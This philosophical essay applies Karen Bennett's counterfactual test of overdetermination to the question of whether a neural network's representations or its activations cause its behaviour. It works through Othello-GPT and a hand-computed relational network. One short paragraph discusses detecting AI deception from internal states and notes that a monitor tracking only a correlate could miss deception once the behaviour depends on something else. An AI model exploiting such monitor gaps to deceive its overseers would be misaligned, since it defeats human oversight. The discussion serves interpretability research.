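# Counterfactual tests of overdetermination for attributing a neural network's behaviour to its internal representations

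## Representations, activations and the question of which one causes behaviour

A counterfactual test of overdetermination checks whether an effect has two separate causes by considering what would have happened had each occurred without the other. In the standard example, two bullets from a firing squad hit a person at the same moment, and either alone would have been fatal. The philosopher Karen Bennett developed such a test for the old problem of whether a thought can cause a bodily movement that some brain process is already sufficient to cause. Artificial neural networks raise a similar problem. A network consists of layers of simple numerical units, and each layer computes its values from earlier ones. Researchers sometimes explain a network's behaviour by what it represents and sometimes by the values of its units. Applying Bennett's test to networks therefore means combining the philosophy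 of mental causation with research on how networks work internally.

Othello-GPT is a convenient example. It is a transformer, the network design behind current language models, and it was trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello without being given the board or the rules. It still predicts legal moves with over 99 per cent accuracy. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues decoded the state of the board from the network's internal numbers and found that editing those numbers to fit another board changed the predicted moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating a model of the board and then using that model to predict moves. The survey *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) goes further, concluding that the represented board "causally determines the model's outputs".

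Suppose that, after twenty moves, the network gives a high probability to the square D3, which is a legal move. One explanation is that the network represented D3 as empty and the neighbouring discs as ones that a move there would flip. Another is that the units in a middle layer took certain values, which the fixed arithmetic of the remaining layers turned into that prediction. Both explanations look correct. Did the representation cause the prediction, or did the activations? If both did, is the prediction overdetermined, like the death of the firing squad's victim?

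An activation pattern (A) is the values that a chosen set of units takes on one input. A representation (R) is an internal state that carries information about a feature and that the network uses in behaviour concerning that feature. A realiser is an activation pattern in virtue of which a representation is present, and one representation may have many realisers. The readout map is the function that assigns each activation pattern the representation it realises, if any.

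Researchers estimate the readout map with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some feature from the activations. The probe in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) maps 512 activations to 64 × 3 scores, one for each of the three possible states of each square. The highest score for each square gives its predicted state. A probe can differ from the true readout map because it picks up information whether or not the network uses it. It also returns a full board for any 512 numbers, including patterns that no game would produce and that may realise no representation.

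### Vehicle and content

In machine learning, "representation" often means any intermediate activation. R and A are then the same thing by definition, so the question of which one causes behaviour does not arise. Philosophers use the word more narrowly and distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the vehicle as the internal thing that does the representing and the content as the external condition it represents. Here the content is that D3 is empty, and the vehicle is whatever aspect of the activations carries that content. Researchers blur the two when they speak of "features". The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which "feature" sometimes means a curve detector inside a network and sometimes the curve in the picture.

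The candidate cause is Othello-GPT's internal state of representing D3 as empty. The content of that representation concerns a board the network never sees, and nobody supposes that a fact about the board directly changes the network's activations, so the dispute over causes is not between vehicle and content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes up one way to picture the internal state, proposed by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The vehicle may be a set of points in the space of possible activation values, rather than a neuron or group of neurons. Each activation pattern is then one point, and the network is in the representational state whenever its activations fall in the set.

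Which set of activations realises a representation depends on the representation's content, which is harder to determine than it looks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says that any serious theory has to explain how a state gets a determinate content when it is statistically related to many things at once. In Othello-GPT, for example, Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs. Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), used "mine" (the discs of the player about to move), "yours" (the opponent's discs) and "empty" (vacant squares). Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two schemes, so correlation with the board cannot decide between them. The choice still matters for causation. Only one of "this disc is black" and "this disc is mine" changes truth value when the turn passes,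 so they have different realisers.

### When a state counts as a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. She divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns an input into a vector of activations, and a downstream part, which turns that vector into an output. She calls the vectors for all of a task's inputs a pattern of activations, which is broader than the single-input pattern A. The pattern represents a property if it bears information about the property (Information), the system uses that information to perform the task (Use), and a vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input (Misrepresentation). She illustrates the third criterion with a language model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across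 the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher proposes that the model misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if the model has states that can misrepresent parts of speech.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for a system's internal state R to represent a feature z, but leaves open whether each is necessary.

- Information: R carries information about z. In the mathematical sense, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) is greater than zero, where H is entropy, the average surprise in learning a variable's value. Knowing z makes R less surprising.
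- Exploitability: the system can condition its z-related behaviour on R in a way that fits what R is about.
- Behaviour: exploiting the information enables robust z-related behaviour, that is, behaviour that survives small changes in the surroundings.
- Role: R plays a causal role in the mechanisms that drive this behaviour.

The last condition keeps us from finding representations everywhere. A map of Toronto carries information about the printer's ink as well as the streets, but a walker who navigates by it does nothing related to the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

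Yetman regards the two accounts as mostly complementary, though Yetman allows a wider range of contents and disagrees with Harding about tasks and error. Harding ties representation to a particular task. Yetman replies that a map of Toronto helps to explain a walk between any two points in the city, and that a representation should likewise explain behaviour across tasks. On error, Harding holds that misrepresentation explains a system's failures. Yetman objects that an inaccurate representation can lead to success and an accurate one to failure: a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else serves a highway driver well, while someone who systematically misreads an accurate map will reliably get lost. This objection counts against Harding's 2023 wording, on which misrepresentation is precisely what explains a failure. It has much less force against a later version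 of the paper, where Harding makes misrepresentation one source of failure among others and grants that it does not always harm performance. The dispute about tasks matters more to the question of causes than the dispute about error, because it would be odd for a cause to exist only relative to a task.

Both authors build a causal role into what a representation is. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes Harding's Use criterion as the claim that representations are causes of the model's behaviour. But the test for use doesn't establish whether the representation (R) or the activations (A) cause the behaviour. An experimenter removes the information from the activations and checks whether performance drops, which requires changing the activation values. R and A therefore change together, and a drop in performance is consistent with either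 being the cause.

### Supervenience and multiple realisation

A small network that Geiger and colleagues wrote out by hand shows how the two are related. It receives two pairs of objects, coded as numbers, and computes whether both pairs stand in the same relation, both matching or both not. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, it has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

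Inputs of 4 and 4 give the activation pattern (0, 0). Inputs of 5 and 2 give (3, 0), and inputs of 2 and 5 give (0, 3). Under the readout map, a pattern realises "same" if its two hidden values are equal and "different" if they are not.

The representation supervenes on the activations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) defines properties of one kind as supervening on properties of another when no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. For example, a forgery that matches the original painting molecule for molecule must also match its arrangement of colours. Similarly, the little network cannot change from "same" to "different" unless its two numbers change. But the numbers can change without changing the representation, as when they go from (3, 0) to (0, 3) and it remains "different".

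That second fact is multiple realisation, in which one representation has several realisers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with memory, which may depend on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees. It also reports a long-running objection that the supposedly different realisers may share some property that is actually responsible for the effects. The network's next layer adds h₁ and h₂ together, so (3, 0) and (0, 3) have exactly the same effects, and a sceptic could count them as one realiser. But (5, 0) has a different sum and also realises "different", so "different" has more than one realiser even if the first two patterns count as one. "Same" has only one realiser among the patterns that inputs can produce, (0, 0). Multiple realisation therefore has to be checked separately for each representation, even within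 the same two units.

No input in the example produces the pattern (3, 3). The equality rule would class this pattern as "same", but the next layer would receive a sum of 6, as it does from (6, 0), and the network would behave as if the objects differed. Geiger and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the map be partial, so it may have no value for patterns that don't occur when the network runs normally.

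Philosophers disagree about how strong the "cannot" in supervenience is for minds. Most accept that a mental difference requires a physical one under the actual laws of nature, but some hold that a physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack consciousness in a world with other laws. For a network with fixed weights and a fixed readout map, the "cannot" is mathematical, because a function gives only one output for each input. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) likewise treats supervenience in the mind as a function from brain states to mental states, and multiple realisation as several brain states mapping to one mental state. It concludes that the exclusion problem, the worry that a sufficient lower-level cause leaves no causal role for a higher-level one, arises in any system with levels of abstraction.

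### The exclusion problem

Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, sets out the problem as five claims about minds that cannot all be true. The last column of the table adapts these claims to networks.

| Claim | For a mind | For a network |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctness | Mental properties, and perhaps mental events, are not identical with physical ones. | A representation is not identical with the activation pattern that realises it. |
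| Completeness | Anything physical that happens has a sufficient physical cause. | Any output has a sufficient cause in an activation pattern. |
| Efficacy | Some mental events have physical effects, at times because of their mental properties. | Some representations have effects on the output, at times because of what they represent. |
| Non-overdetermination | The effects of mental causes are not regularly like deaths by firing squad. | Outputs that representations cause are not regularly like deaths by firing squad. |
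| Exclusion | An effect with more than one sufficient cause is overdetermined. | An output with more than one sufficient cause is overdetermined. |

The representation of the board caused the prediction of D3 (efficacy), and that representation is not the activation pattern (distinctness). But the activation pattern was sufficient for the prediction on its own (completeness). The prediction therefore has two causes, which makes it overdetermined (exclusion). The same reasoning applies to every other move, so overdetermination is routine, which contradicts non-overdetermination.

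The derivation has some weak points. *The Exclusion Problem*, a chapter in a book on mental causation, points out that for minds we have to presume that the physical cause is simultaneous with the mental one and that such cases are common. Both presumptions are safe in a network, because R and A belong to the same layer on the same input and the case recurs with each move. It is less safe to assume that R is a sufficient cause, which the derivation also needs because exclusion concerns sufficient causes, while efficacy makes R only a cause. Representing D3 as empty is not sufficient for predicting D3, since legality also depends on the neighbouring discs. A representation of the whole board and of whose turn it is comes much closer to being sufficient, because the board and the turn determine which moves are legal.

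When the subject is minds, completeness is a substantial thesis about physics that dualists can reject. In a network, it follows from the construction, provided the chosen units are enough to determine the output. A transformer mixes information across input positions, so the 512 numbers at the latest move may not be enough, but the whole layer at every position is. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, prefers the name "completeness" to the usual "closure" because "closure" suggests that physical effects have only physical causes, which would settle the question in advance. With networks, it is easy to confuse the claim that the numbers suffice for the output with the claim that nothing else causes it. Bennett also doesn't count causes on a single chain as overdetermining their effect. Otherwise every output would be overdetermined many times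 over, since layer four suffices for it and so does layer five.

These claims cannot all be true, so at least one must be rejected. Rejecting distinctness makes R identical to A, which is hard to reconcile with one representation having many realisers, at least if the identity is meant to hold between kinds of state and not just between particular instances. Rejecting efficacy means that representations do not cause behaviour. Rejecting completeness requires an output that the network's arithmetic does not determine. Accepting regular overdetermination means believing that two independent sufficient causes occur together on every move. Bennett rejects exclusion, but insists that anyone who does so must explain why two sufficient causes do not overdetermine their effect. Her counterfactual test is meant to provide that explanation. Rejecting exclusion does not show that the mental causes anything;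 it only removes one argument that it cannot. Bennett compares that argument to turning away a job candidate because there are no openings, rather than because of any fault in the candidate.

### Causal explanation or summary

People often say that a network did one thing because it represented another, and the question here is whether such claims can be causal explanations. Geiger and colleagues take a causal explanation to identify what made a difference to an outcome, to answer questions about what would have happened had things been otherwise, and to allow some control. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) formulates exclusion for explanations as the principle that when one set of properties gives a complete causal explanation of an event, no other set can causally explain it. Weslake asks whether there are principled grounds for rejecting this. If exclusion were true, no representational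 explanation of a network would be causal, since a complete explanation in terms of activations and weights always exists. A representational explanation would at best be a summary, useful for prediction on familiar inputs.

Even if the exclusion problem is answered, there is another argument for the summary view. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that theories in computational neuroscience and psychology describe processes in purely causal terms, and that content is part of a gloss that theorists add for practical reasons, such as sorting a system's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* defends the opposing view, that content helps explain behaviour in some studies. The exclusion problem is separate from Egan's doubt about content, because it would threaten R even if R's content were beyond dispute.

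The difference matters in practice. Williams and colleagues discuss the hope of detecting deception from a model's internal states, and they report an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state carrying information about truth is a belief only if the system uses it. A monitor that detects only a correlate of deceptive behaviour could keep reporting that correlate after the behaviour has come to depend on something else.

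Representational explanations have the clear advantage that a single one can cover many cases. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. A neuron-by-neuron account has to explain each route separately, while one appeal to the squirrel's goal and its sense of space explains them all. Othello-GPT can likewise arrive at an empty D3 through many games, with different activations each time, and "It represented D3 as empty" covers every one. But a good summary of the activations would also cover them all, so this breadth doesn't show that the representation is a cause. To show that, one needs to know what the network would have done with the same representation and different activations.

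## Bennett's counterfactual test and its non-vacuity condition

Two causes can each be sufficient for an effect without overdetermining it, according to Bennett (2003), in *Why the Exclusion Problem Seems Intractable*. Overdetermination also requires that each cause would have produced the effect without the other. Stated exactly, c₁ and c₂ overdetermine an effect e only if both of these conditionals are non-vacuously true:

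- If c₁ had happened without c₂, e would still have happened: (c₁ & ¬c₂) □→ e
- If c₂ had happened without c₁, e would still have happened: (c₂ & ¬c₁) □→ e

The sign ¬ means "not". A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case", written A □→ C. It is vacuously true when it counts as true only because A is impossible.

In a firing squad of two, the victim would still have died if the first shooter had fired and the second had not, and equally if the second had fired and the first had not. Either situation could have arisen, so neither conditional is vacuous and the death meets the condition. In *Exclusion Again*, Bennett uses the same pair of conditionals to distinguish overdetermination from three other arrangements:

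| Arrangement | Example | c₁ without c₂, then e | c₂ without c₁, then e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | Suzy's rock (c₁) and Billy's rock (c₂) hit a window together, and either would have broken it. | True | True |
| Joint causation | Two people push a stalled car that neither could move alone. | False | False |
| Only one cause | Suzy throws a rock at the window (c₁) while Billy ties his shoes (c₂). | True | False |
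| One event under two names | Suzy's throw (c₁) is the throw that her mother saw (c₂). | Vacuous | Vacuous |

The results depend on how finely one describes the effect. Some philosophers treat the precise time and manner of an event as essential to it. On their view, two rocks breaking a window is a different event from one rock breaking it, so neither rock alone would have caused the breaking that actually happened. Both conditionals are then false, and the apparent overdetermination counts as joint causation. Bennett observes in her 2024 paper that even this argument relies on the two conditionals. The usual verdict on the firing squad requires e to be something like the victim's dying at that time, however many bullets are involved.

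The test's result also depends on how the causes are described. Bennett discusses a case from Martin Jones in which Billy stands closer to the victim than Suzy does and waits a split second to make sure that she has fired. If she had not, he would have fired into the air. Both bullets hit the victim at the same moment. This looks like overdetermination, but the victim would not have died if Billy had fired and Suzy had not. Bennett replies that the relevant cause is Billy's firing at the victim, which would have been fatal on its own, or else that some later pair of events overdetermines the death and the two firings do so only derivatively. *Counterfactuals, Overdetermination and Mental Causation* (Aimar, 2011) describes a variant in which redescribing the shots does not help, because a bullet-proof glass would have risen to protect the victim if one of the shooters had not fired.

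### How to evaluate the conditionals

On the most popular account, which David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed, one evaluates a counterfactual by looking at the possible situations that differ least from the actual one while making the "if" part true. Philosophers call these complete alternative situations possible worlds, and they call the most similar ones the closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives Lewis's version of the rule. A □→ C is true if and only if one of the following holds:

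- there is no accessible world in which A is true; or
- some accessible world in which A and C are both true is closer than any accessible world in which A is true and C is false.

An accessible world is one that is possible in the relevant sense. If there is always a closest world or group of closest worlds, the rule amounts to requiring that C be true in all the closest accessible worlds where A is true.

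For the firing squad, we start from the actual execution and change only what is needed for the second shooter not to fire. The first shooter's aim and the victim's position stay the same, so the victim dies. Possible worlds in which the first rifle jams at the same moment depart further from what happened, so they are not the closest.

The words "without c₂" are essential. Since the first shooter did fire and the victim did die, "if the first shooter had fired, the victim would have died" is automatically true, because no world is closer to the actual world than itself. Adding a condition to the "if" part can change whether the conditional is true. For example, this match would have lit if I had struck it, but not if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. Removing the second cause can likewise show that the first would not have been enough without it.

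The test also rules out backtracking, which means reasoning from the missing event to whatever might have prevented it. Suppose that only a cloud of dust would have stopped the second shooter, and that the dust would also have spoiled the first shooter's aim. Someone who backtracks could argue that if the second had not fired, there must have been dust, so the victim would have survived. In an essay on Bennett's solution, Hallman quotes Bennett's instruction that "you cannot backtrack, looking for the reason the one event failed to occur". One removes the shot and leaves the earlier history unchanged. According to Hallman, Bennett also forbids replacing the shot with a similar event. Hallman compares this to an experiment on aggression that varies testosterone while holding serotonin constant, since varying both would leave it unclear which one made the difference.

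### Why vacuous truths do not count

The first clause of Lewis's rule makes every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part true. Kocurek explains this by analogy in *Counterpossibles*. If there are no zebras in an office, it is trivially true that all the zebras in the office are wearing trousers. Similarly, if A is true in no possible world, then C is true in all of the closest worlds where A is true, whatever C may be. The main rival to the Lewis–Stalnaker account requires C to hold in every accessible world where A does, and it has the same consequence.

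A vacuously true conditional cannot help to show that a cause was enough to produce its effect, because it would be just as true with the opposite ending. French (2024), in *Reflection*, gives the examples "If Sally were to square the circle, we would be surprised" and "If Sally were to square the circle, we would not be surprised". The standard account makes both sentences true because squaring the circle is impossible.

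If vacuous truths counted, a single cause paired with itself would meet Bennett's condition. For Suzy's throw, both conditionals would be "If Suzy's throw had happened without Suzy's throw, the window would still have broken". This is vacuously true because its "if" part is impossible, so the test could not distinguish one throw from two.

The same problem arises for distinct causes when one necessitates the other. Suppose a rock weighing exactly 300 grams breaks the window. A 300-gram rock's hitting the window necessitates a rock's hitting the window, and we could reasonably call either sufficient for the breakage. If a rock had hit the window but not one of exactly 300 grams, the window would still have broken, because a rock of 299 or 301 grams would also have broken it. It is also true, but only vacuously, that the window would have broken if a 300-gram rock had hit it without any rock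 hitting it. Without the non-vacuity condition, this pair would pass the test, just as the two bullets do. In general, any cause could pass alongside one it necessitates, if the less specific cause could have produced the effect in another form.

Requiring non-vacuous truth is equivalent to adding a possibility claim to each conditional. With ◇ for "it is possible that", the first becomes:

◇(c₁ & ¬c₂) and (c₁ & ¬c₂) □→ e

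Kocurek notes that one can define a new conditional that is false, rather than true, when its "if" part is impossible. Someone who thought ordinary counterfactuals already worked this way would not need to state the non-vacuity condition separately.

The relevant kind of impossibility is metaphysical, meaning that there is no way at all for the "if" part to be true. Conflict with the laws of nature is not enough. "If something had travelled faster than light" describes a physical impossibility, but Kocurek points out that such conditionals do not raise the same puzzle about vacuity. So even if a law of nature guarantees that c₁ always comes with c₂, a conditional that starts with "c₁ without c₂" can still be non-vacuous.

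Some philosophers, whom Kocurek calls nonvacuists, deny that all counterfactuals with impossible "if" parts are true. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger" sounds false, for example. Nonvacuists usually add impossible worlds to the account, so that a counterfactual's truth depends on the closest worlds, possible or impossible. It's difficult to say what makes one impossible world closer than another. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, defends the orthodox view that all such counterfactuals are true, and blames the impression of falsity on a fallible rule of thumb. We normally assume that two counterfactuals with the same "if" part and incompatible endings cannot both be true. It seems obvious that Hobbes would not have ended world hunger, so we reject the claim that he would have. According to Williamson, this rule works well only when the "if" part is possible.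 Kocurek objects that some philosophers still judge such sentences false even when they know that the "if" part is impossible.

We can use Bennett's test without taking a side in this dispute if "non-vacuously true" means "true, and with a possible 'if' part". If nonvacuists let impossible "if" parts count, they would have to decide whether the window breaks in the closest impossible world where a 300-gram rock hits it and no rock hits it. I doubt anyone's judgement about such a world is good enough to support a conclusion about causes.

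### What passing and failing show

The words "only if" make passing the test necessary for overdetermination, but a pair of causes can pass without overdetermining the effect. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the window and Billy's flies through the empty frame a second later. Either throw would have broken the window without the other, so both conditionals are non-vacuously true. But only Suzy's throw broke it, so the effect was not overdetermined. Bennett adds that overdetermination requires each candidate to be causally sufficient for the effect, which Billy's throw was not on this occasion.

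The late rock also shows that Bennett's four-way classification is too simple. She says that if only one candidate was a cause, only one conditional will be true. That holds for Billy's shoelaces, but when the other candidate is a backup that would have taken over, both conditionals are true. One true and one false conditional also don't establish that there was only one cause. Jones's two shooters produce that pattern, at least if the candidates are simply their firings, although both bullets hit the victim.

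The test takes two causes of an effect as given and checks whether they are related as the bullets are, so it cannot identify what caused the effect. This suits the exclusion problem, which arises from the assumption that mental events cause physical ones. *Overdetermination, Causal Exclusion, and the Insufficiency of Mental Causation* challenges the further assumption that a mental event is sufficient for its effect and proposes that it is only necessary. If so, the exclusion claim does not apply.

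### Using the test to reject exclusion

Bennett's solution to the exclusion problem is compatibilism, the view that a mental event and a physical event can both be sufficient for an effect without overdetermining it. The term comes from Terence Horgan, and Weslake uses it more broadly than Bennett does. Aimar sets out her argument in three steps:

1. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if both conditionals are non-vacuously true.
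2. When a mental event and the physical event underlying it are both sufficient for an effect, the conditionals are not both non-vacuously true.
3. Such effects therefore have two sufficient causes without being overdetermined, so exclusion is false.

The argument is valid. Aimar rejects both premises, using the bullet-proof glass against the first.

To see the case for the second premise, suppose I touch a hot stove, certain nerve fibres fire, I feel pain, and my hand jerks back. The relevant conditional is that if I had felt the pain without those fibres firing, my hand would still have jerked back. Hallman explains why a nonreductive physicalist, who thinks mental properties are distinct from physical ones but depend on them entirely, should not call this conditional vacuous. That would mean no creature without such fibres could feel pain, which contradicts multiple realisation. Calling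 the conditional false is also unattractive, because it suggests the pain was not enough to move the hand. The ban on replacements raises a further difficulty, because if we remove the fibres' firing and put nothing in its place, the physicalist will say the pain disappears too. Bennett acknowledges that this conditional is complicated for physicalists, and her argument does not depend on it.

She relies instead on the conditional in which the fibres fire without the pain. Whether it is vacuous or false depends on what counts as a sufficient cause. On a strict view, the firing is sufficient only together with much else, including how the fibres connect to the rest of the body. For a physicalist, that larger event metaphysically necessitates the pain, so it could not have happened without the pain and the conditional is vacuous. On a looser view, the firing alone is sufficient in the circumstances.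 It could have happened without the pain, but Bennett holds that the conditional is then false, because the surroundings would have been different and the hand would not have jerked back. On either view the conditional is not non-vacuously true, which is enough to rule out overdetermination.

Others have tried to avoid the exclusion problem by changing the account of causation. Philosophers distinguish production, in which a cause transfers something such as energy to its effect, from dependence, in which the effect would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without the cause. Having two causes may seem harmless if the effect merely depends on both, even if it seems excessive for both to supply energy. Bennett replies that people who think of causation as dependence still accept that a death is overdetermined when two bullets from a firing squad are each enough to kill the victim.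 The simplest dependence theory implies that neither bullet caused the death, since the victim would still have died if either one had been missing, and its supporters regard this as a fault to correct. Any adequate theory of causation therefore has to allow some effects with two causes to be overdetermined, so showing that mental causation is different also requires examining how the two causes are related.

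Morris, in *Against Disanalogy-Style Responses to the Exclusion Problem*, objects to this approach of pointing out differences from the textbook cases, and suggests that unclear use of the word "overdetermination" may hide its weaknesses. Bennett agrees that the choice of words is not important. One could say instead that mental causes overdetermine their effects harmlessly. I think her answer works against the complaint that mental causation would require an enormous coincidence, because a physical event that necessitates a mental one does not coincide with it by chance. It is less effective against someone who thinks a second sufficient cause is objectionable even when the first necessitates it.

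### Why dualists cannot use the same argument

Property dualists also say that mental properties are distinct from physical ones, but they think only contingent laws of nature connect the two. Bennett (2007) argues that this prevents them from rejecting exclusion in the way physicalists can. Dualists believe that pain could occur without the fibres, and even without any physical basis. They will also want to say that the pain would still have moved the hand, since otherwise it looks insufficient to move it. One of the conditionals is therefore non-vacuously true.

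The other conditional is not vacuous either. The dualist thinks that the physical cause, however much of the physical surroundings she includes in it, could have occurred without the pain, because the law connecting them could have failed. Whether the conditional is false depends on what happens in the closest world where the fibres fire without pain. We could change the physical facts, for example by disconnecting the fibres, or we could keep those facts and suppose that the law connecting fibres with pain failed just this once. On Lewis's account of similarity, a small, local violation of law is a lesser change than a widespread difference in particular facts, so nothing physical is different in the closest world. If every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, the hand still jerks back there.

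Both conditionals are now non-vacuously true, as they are for the firing squad. The dualist therefore can't use this argument against exclusion, and if she has no other, she must give up non-overdetermination, efficacy or completeness. The test is only a necessary condition, so meeting it does not prove that her mental and physical causes overdetermine their effects.

The dualist might instead reject Lewis's account of similarity and say that a world with different physical facts and no broken laws is closer. Bennett objects that this would make backtracking normal and give the wrong results for many ordinary counterfactuals. A more limited change would be to adopt the "super-nomological dualism" described in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, which gives the laws connecting mind and body a special modal status. That view is meant to show that the mental has effects at all,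 but it could also help with Bennett's test. If those laws were harder to break than physical ones, then in the closest world where the fibres fire without pain, their surroundings might be different and the hand might stay where it is. Lewis's account could remain in place for ordinary physical counterfactuals. The dualist would still have to explain why these particular laws deserve a special status.

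Someone might also call herself a dualist while accepting that the physical metaphysically necessitates the mental. Bennett doubts that this position is coherent, but says that if it is, its supporters may use her solution. Her argument depends on the connection being necessary, not on what the overall view is called.

That necessity requires physicalists to give up the idea that the mental is an independent cause, and Bennett accepts this. In her view, completely independent mental and physical causes would overdetermine the effects they share, and physicalists should never have expected mental causes to be independent.

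### Shared causal powers

Another way to reject exclusion appeals to what the two causes have in common. In the 2021 book *Metaphysical Emergence*, Jessica Wilson proposes that the causal powers of a higher-level state are some, but not all, of the powers of the state it depends on. If both states cause an effect through the same power, the effect isn't caused twice. In her 2024 discussion of the book, Bennett compares this to two people jointly paying a bridge toll with a single banknote.

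Bennett argues that if one state's powers are a subset of another's, it does not clearly follow that one of her conditionals is false or vacuous, and that the reverse does not clearly follow either. Suppose that two states share many powers but each also has some of its own. Neither set of powers is then a subset of the other, but one of the conditionals could still be false or vacuous if the unshared powers are irrelevant to the effect.

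In the other direction, suppose that all of c₁'s powers belong to c₂, which also has more. Whether c₂ would have had the same effect without c₁ depends on what else would have changed:

- If c₂ could not have occurred without c₁, the conditional is vacuous.
- If c₂ could have occurred with c₁ and all its powers deleted, the conditional is probably false.
- If c₂ could have occurred without c₁ only by having other, similar powers in place of the missing ones, the conditional is probably non-vacuously true.

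In the last case, the pair could meet Bennett's condition even though the powers of one are a subset of the powers of the other. Bennett puts limited weight on this case because she distrusts readings that allow replacements. She argues that Wilson's subset relation does not determine what would have happened if one state had occurred without the other.

Wilson's proposal seems to have two advantages. It explains why there is no double causation, whereas the counterfactual test only detects its absence, and it implies that higher-level states are causes, since they have powers. Bennett is not convinced by either. Wilson's definition requires higher-level states to have powers, so anyone who doubts that mental states have effects will deny that they fit it. The explanation works only if the powers are numerically the same, because Billy and Suzy can throw two indistinguishable rocks in the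 same way, with powers that match almost exactly, and still overdetermine the breaking of a window. Wilson therefore needs individual powers that one can count and track, so that a single power can belong to two states. Bennett does not argue that such powers don't exist, but she thinks believing in them is a much larger commitment than believing in causes.

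## What the test says about a representation and its activations

The readout map f assigns a representation to each activation pattern, so one equation connects the two candidate causes:

R = f(A)

Suppose that on some input the units take the pattern a, which realises the representation r = f(a). To say that the activation pattern occurred is to say that A = a, and to say that the representation occurred is to say that f(A) = r. With B for the behaviour, Bennett's two conditionals become:

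- R-without-A: had the representation occurred without that activation pattern, the behaviour would still have occurred. (R & ¬A) □→ B
- A-without-R: had the activation pattern occurred without the representation, the behaviour would still have occurred. (A & ¬R) □→ B

The test is easier to apply to a small network than to a person, because we can calculate by hand what the network would have done with the same representation and different activations. Nobody can work out exactly what a person would have done with the same pain and different nerve activity.

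### Reading the results

Each conditional can be non-vacuously true ("true" in the table), false or vacuous.

| R-without-A | A-without-R | What Bennett's test supports | Further reading | What that reading assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Overdetermination remains possible | The behaviour is overdetermined | R and A both caused it, and each was sufficient |
| True | False | No overdetermination | The behaviour follows the representation | Other realisers would give the same result, and the behaviour stops without R |
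| False | True | No overdetermination | The behaviour follows the activations | R-without-A is not false merely because the new realiser blocked the behaviour |
| False | False | No overdetermination | Each needs the other | Both are causes, and no replacement blocked the behaviour |
| Either or both vacuous | | No overdetermination | None from a vacuous half | |

Bennett's test supports only the middle column, because her condition is necessary but not sufficient. Someone who accepts Aimar's bullet-proof glass as a counterexample will not accept that the test supports even that column.

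Both conditionals can be true even when neither candidate had any effect on the output, as in a network that gives the same output whatever its internal state.

The claim that a behaviour follows the representation is much more general than the R-without-A conditional. The conditional concerns only the closest situations in which another pattern realises the same representation, whereas a behaviour that follows the representation should survive any change of realiser. Woodward, in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, names the general condition. Lower-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if, once an intervention has fixed the upper-level variables, further lower-level changes consistent with those values leave the effect alone. For a network, this means that for every pattern a′ in the relevant range:

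if f(a′) = f(a), then B(a′) = B(a)

Woodward (2018) treats this condition as central to how far upper-level explanations can be autonomous. But the condition isn't enough for causation, since the network with a constant output satisfies it too. Showing causation also requires evidence that the behaviour stops when the representation is absent.

That second requirement is supplied by an account of causation as difference-making, on which the effect would occur if the cause were present and would not occur if it were absent. List and Menzies use such an account in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* to argue that whether a sufficient lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one is contingent. A researcher who adopts such an account can infer from the conditionals what caused the behaviour. Bennett's test doesn't include that inference, and Bennett says explicitly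 that the test doesn't presuppose a counterfactual analysis of causation.

A conditional may be false because the surviving candidate was too weak to produce the behaviour, or because whatever replaced the missing candidate blocked the behaviour. Only the first reason justifies saying that the surviving candidate needed the missing one. A vacuous conditional is no evidence about what the behaviour depends on, because it would be vacuous whatever the network did.

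### A network worked by hand

The hand-built network of Geiger and colleagues, which judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, is small enough to follow through every step. Its first layer has the two units already described for the first pair and two like them for the second:

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  and  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Write s for h₁ + h₂ and t for h₃ + h₄. On any input at least one unit of each pair is zero, so s is the distance between the first two inputs and t is the distance between the last two. The second layer computes max(0, s − t), max(0, t − s), s and t. The output unit adds the first two of these values and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

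y = max(0, |s − t| − 0.99(s + t))

An output of 0 means that the two relations match, and a positive output means that they don't.

The last two weights have to be −0.99, and a reader who finds them printed as 0.99 should supply the minus sign. With a plus sign, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give 1.98, so the network would deny that the relations match when both pairs differ. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents a larger version of the network, has −(1 − ε) in the same place, with ε a small number. Rearranging the formula shows why the weights stop just short of −1:

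y = max(0, 0.01 × the larger of s and t − 1.99 × the smaller)

At exactly −1 the first term would disappear and the output would be 0 on every input.

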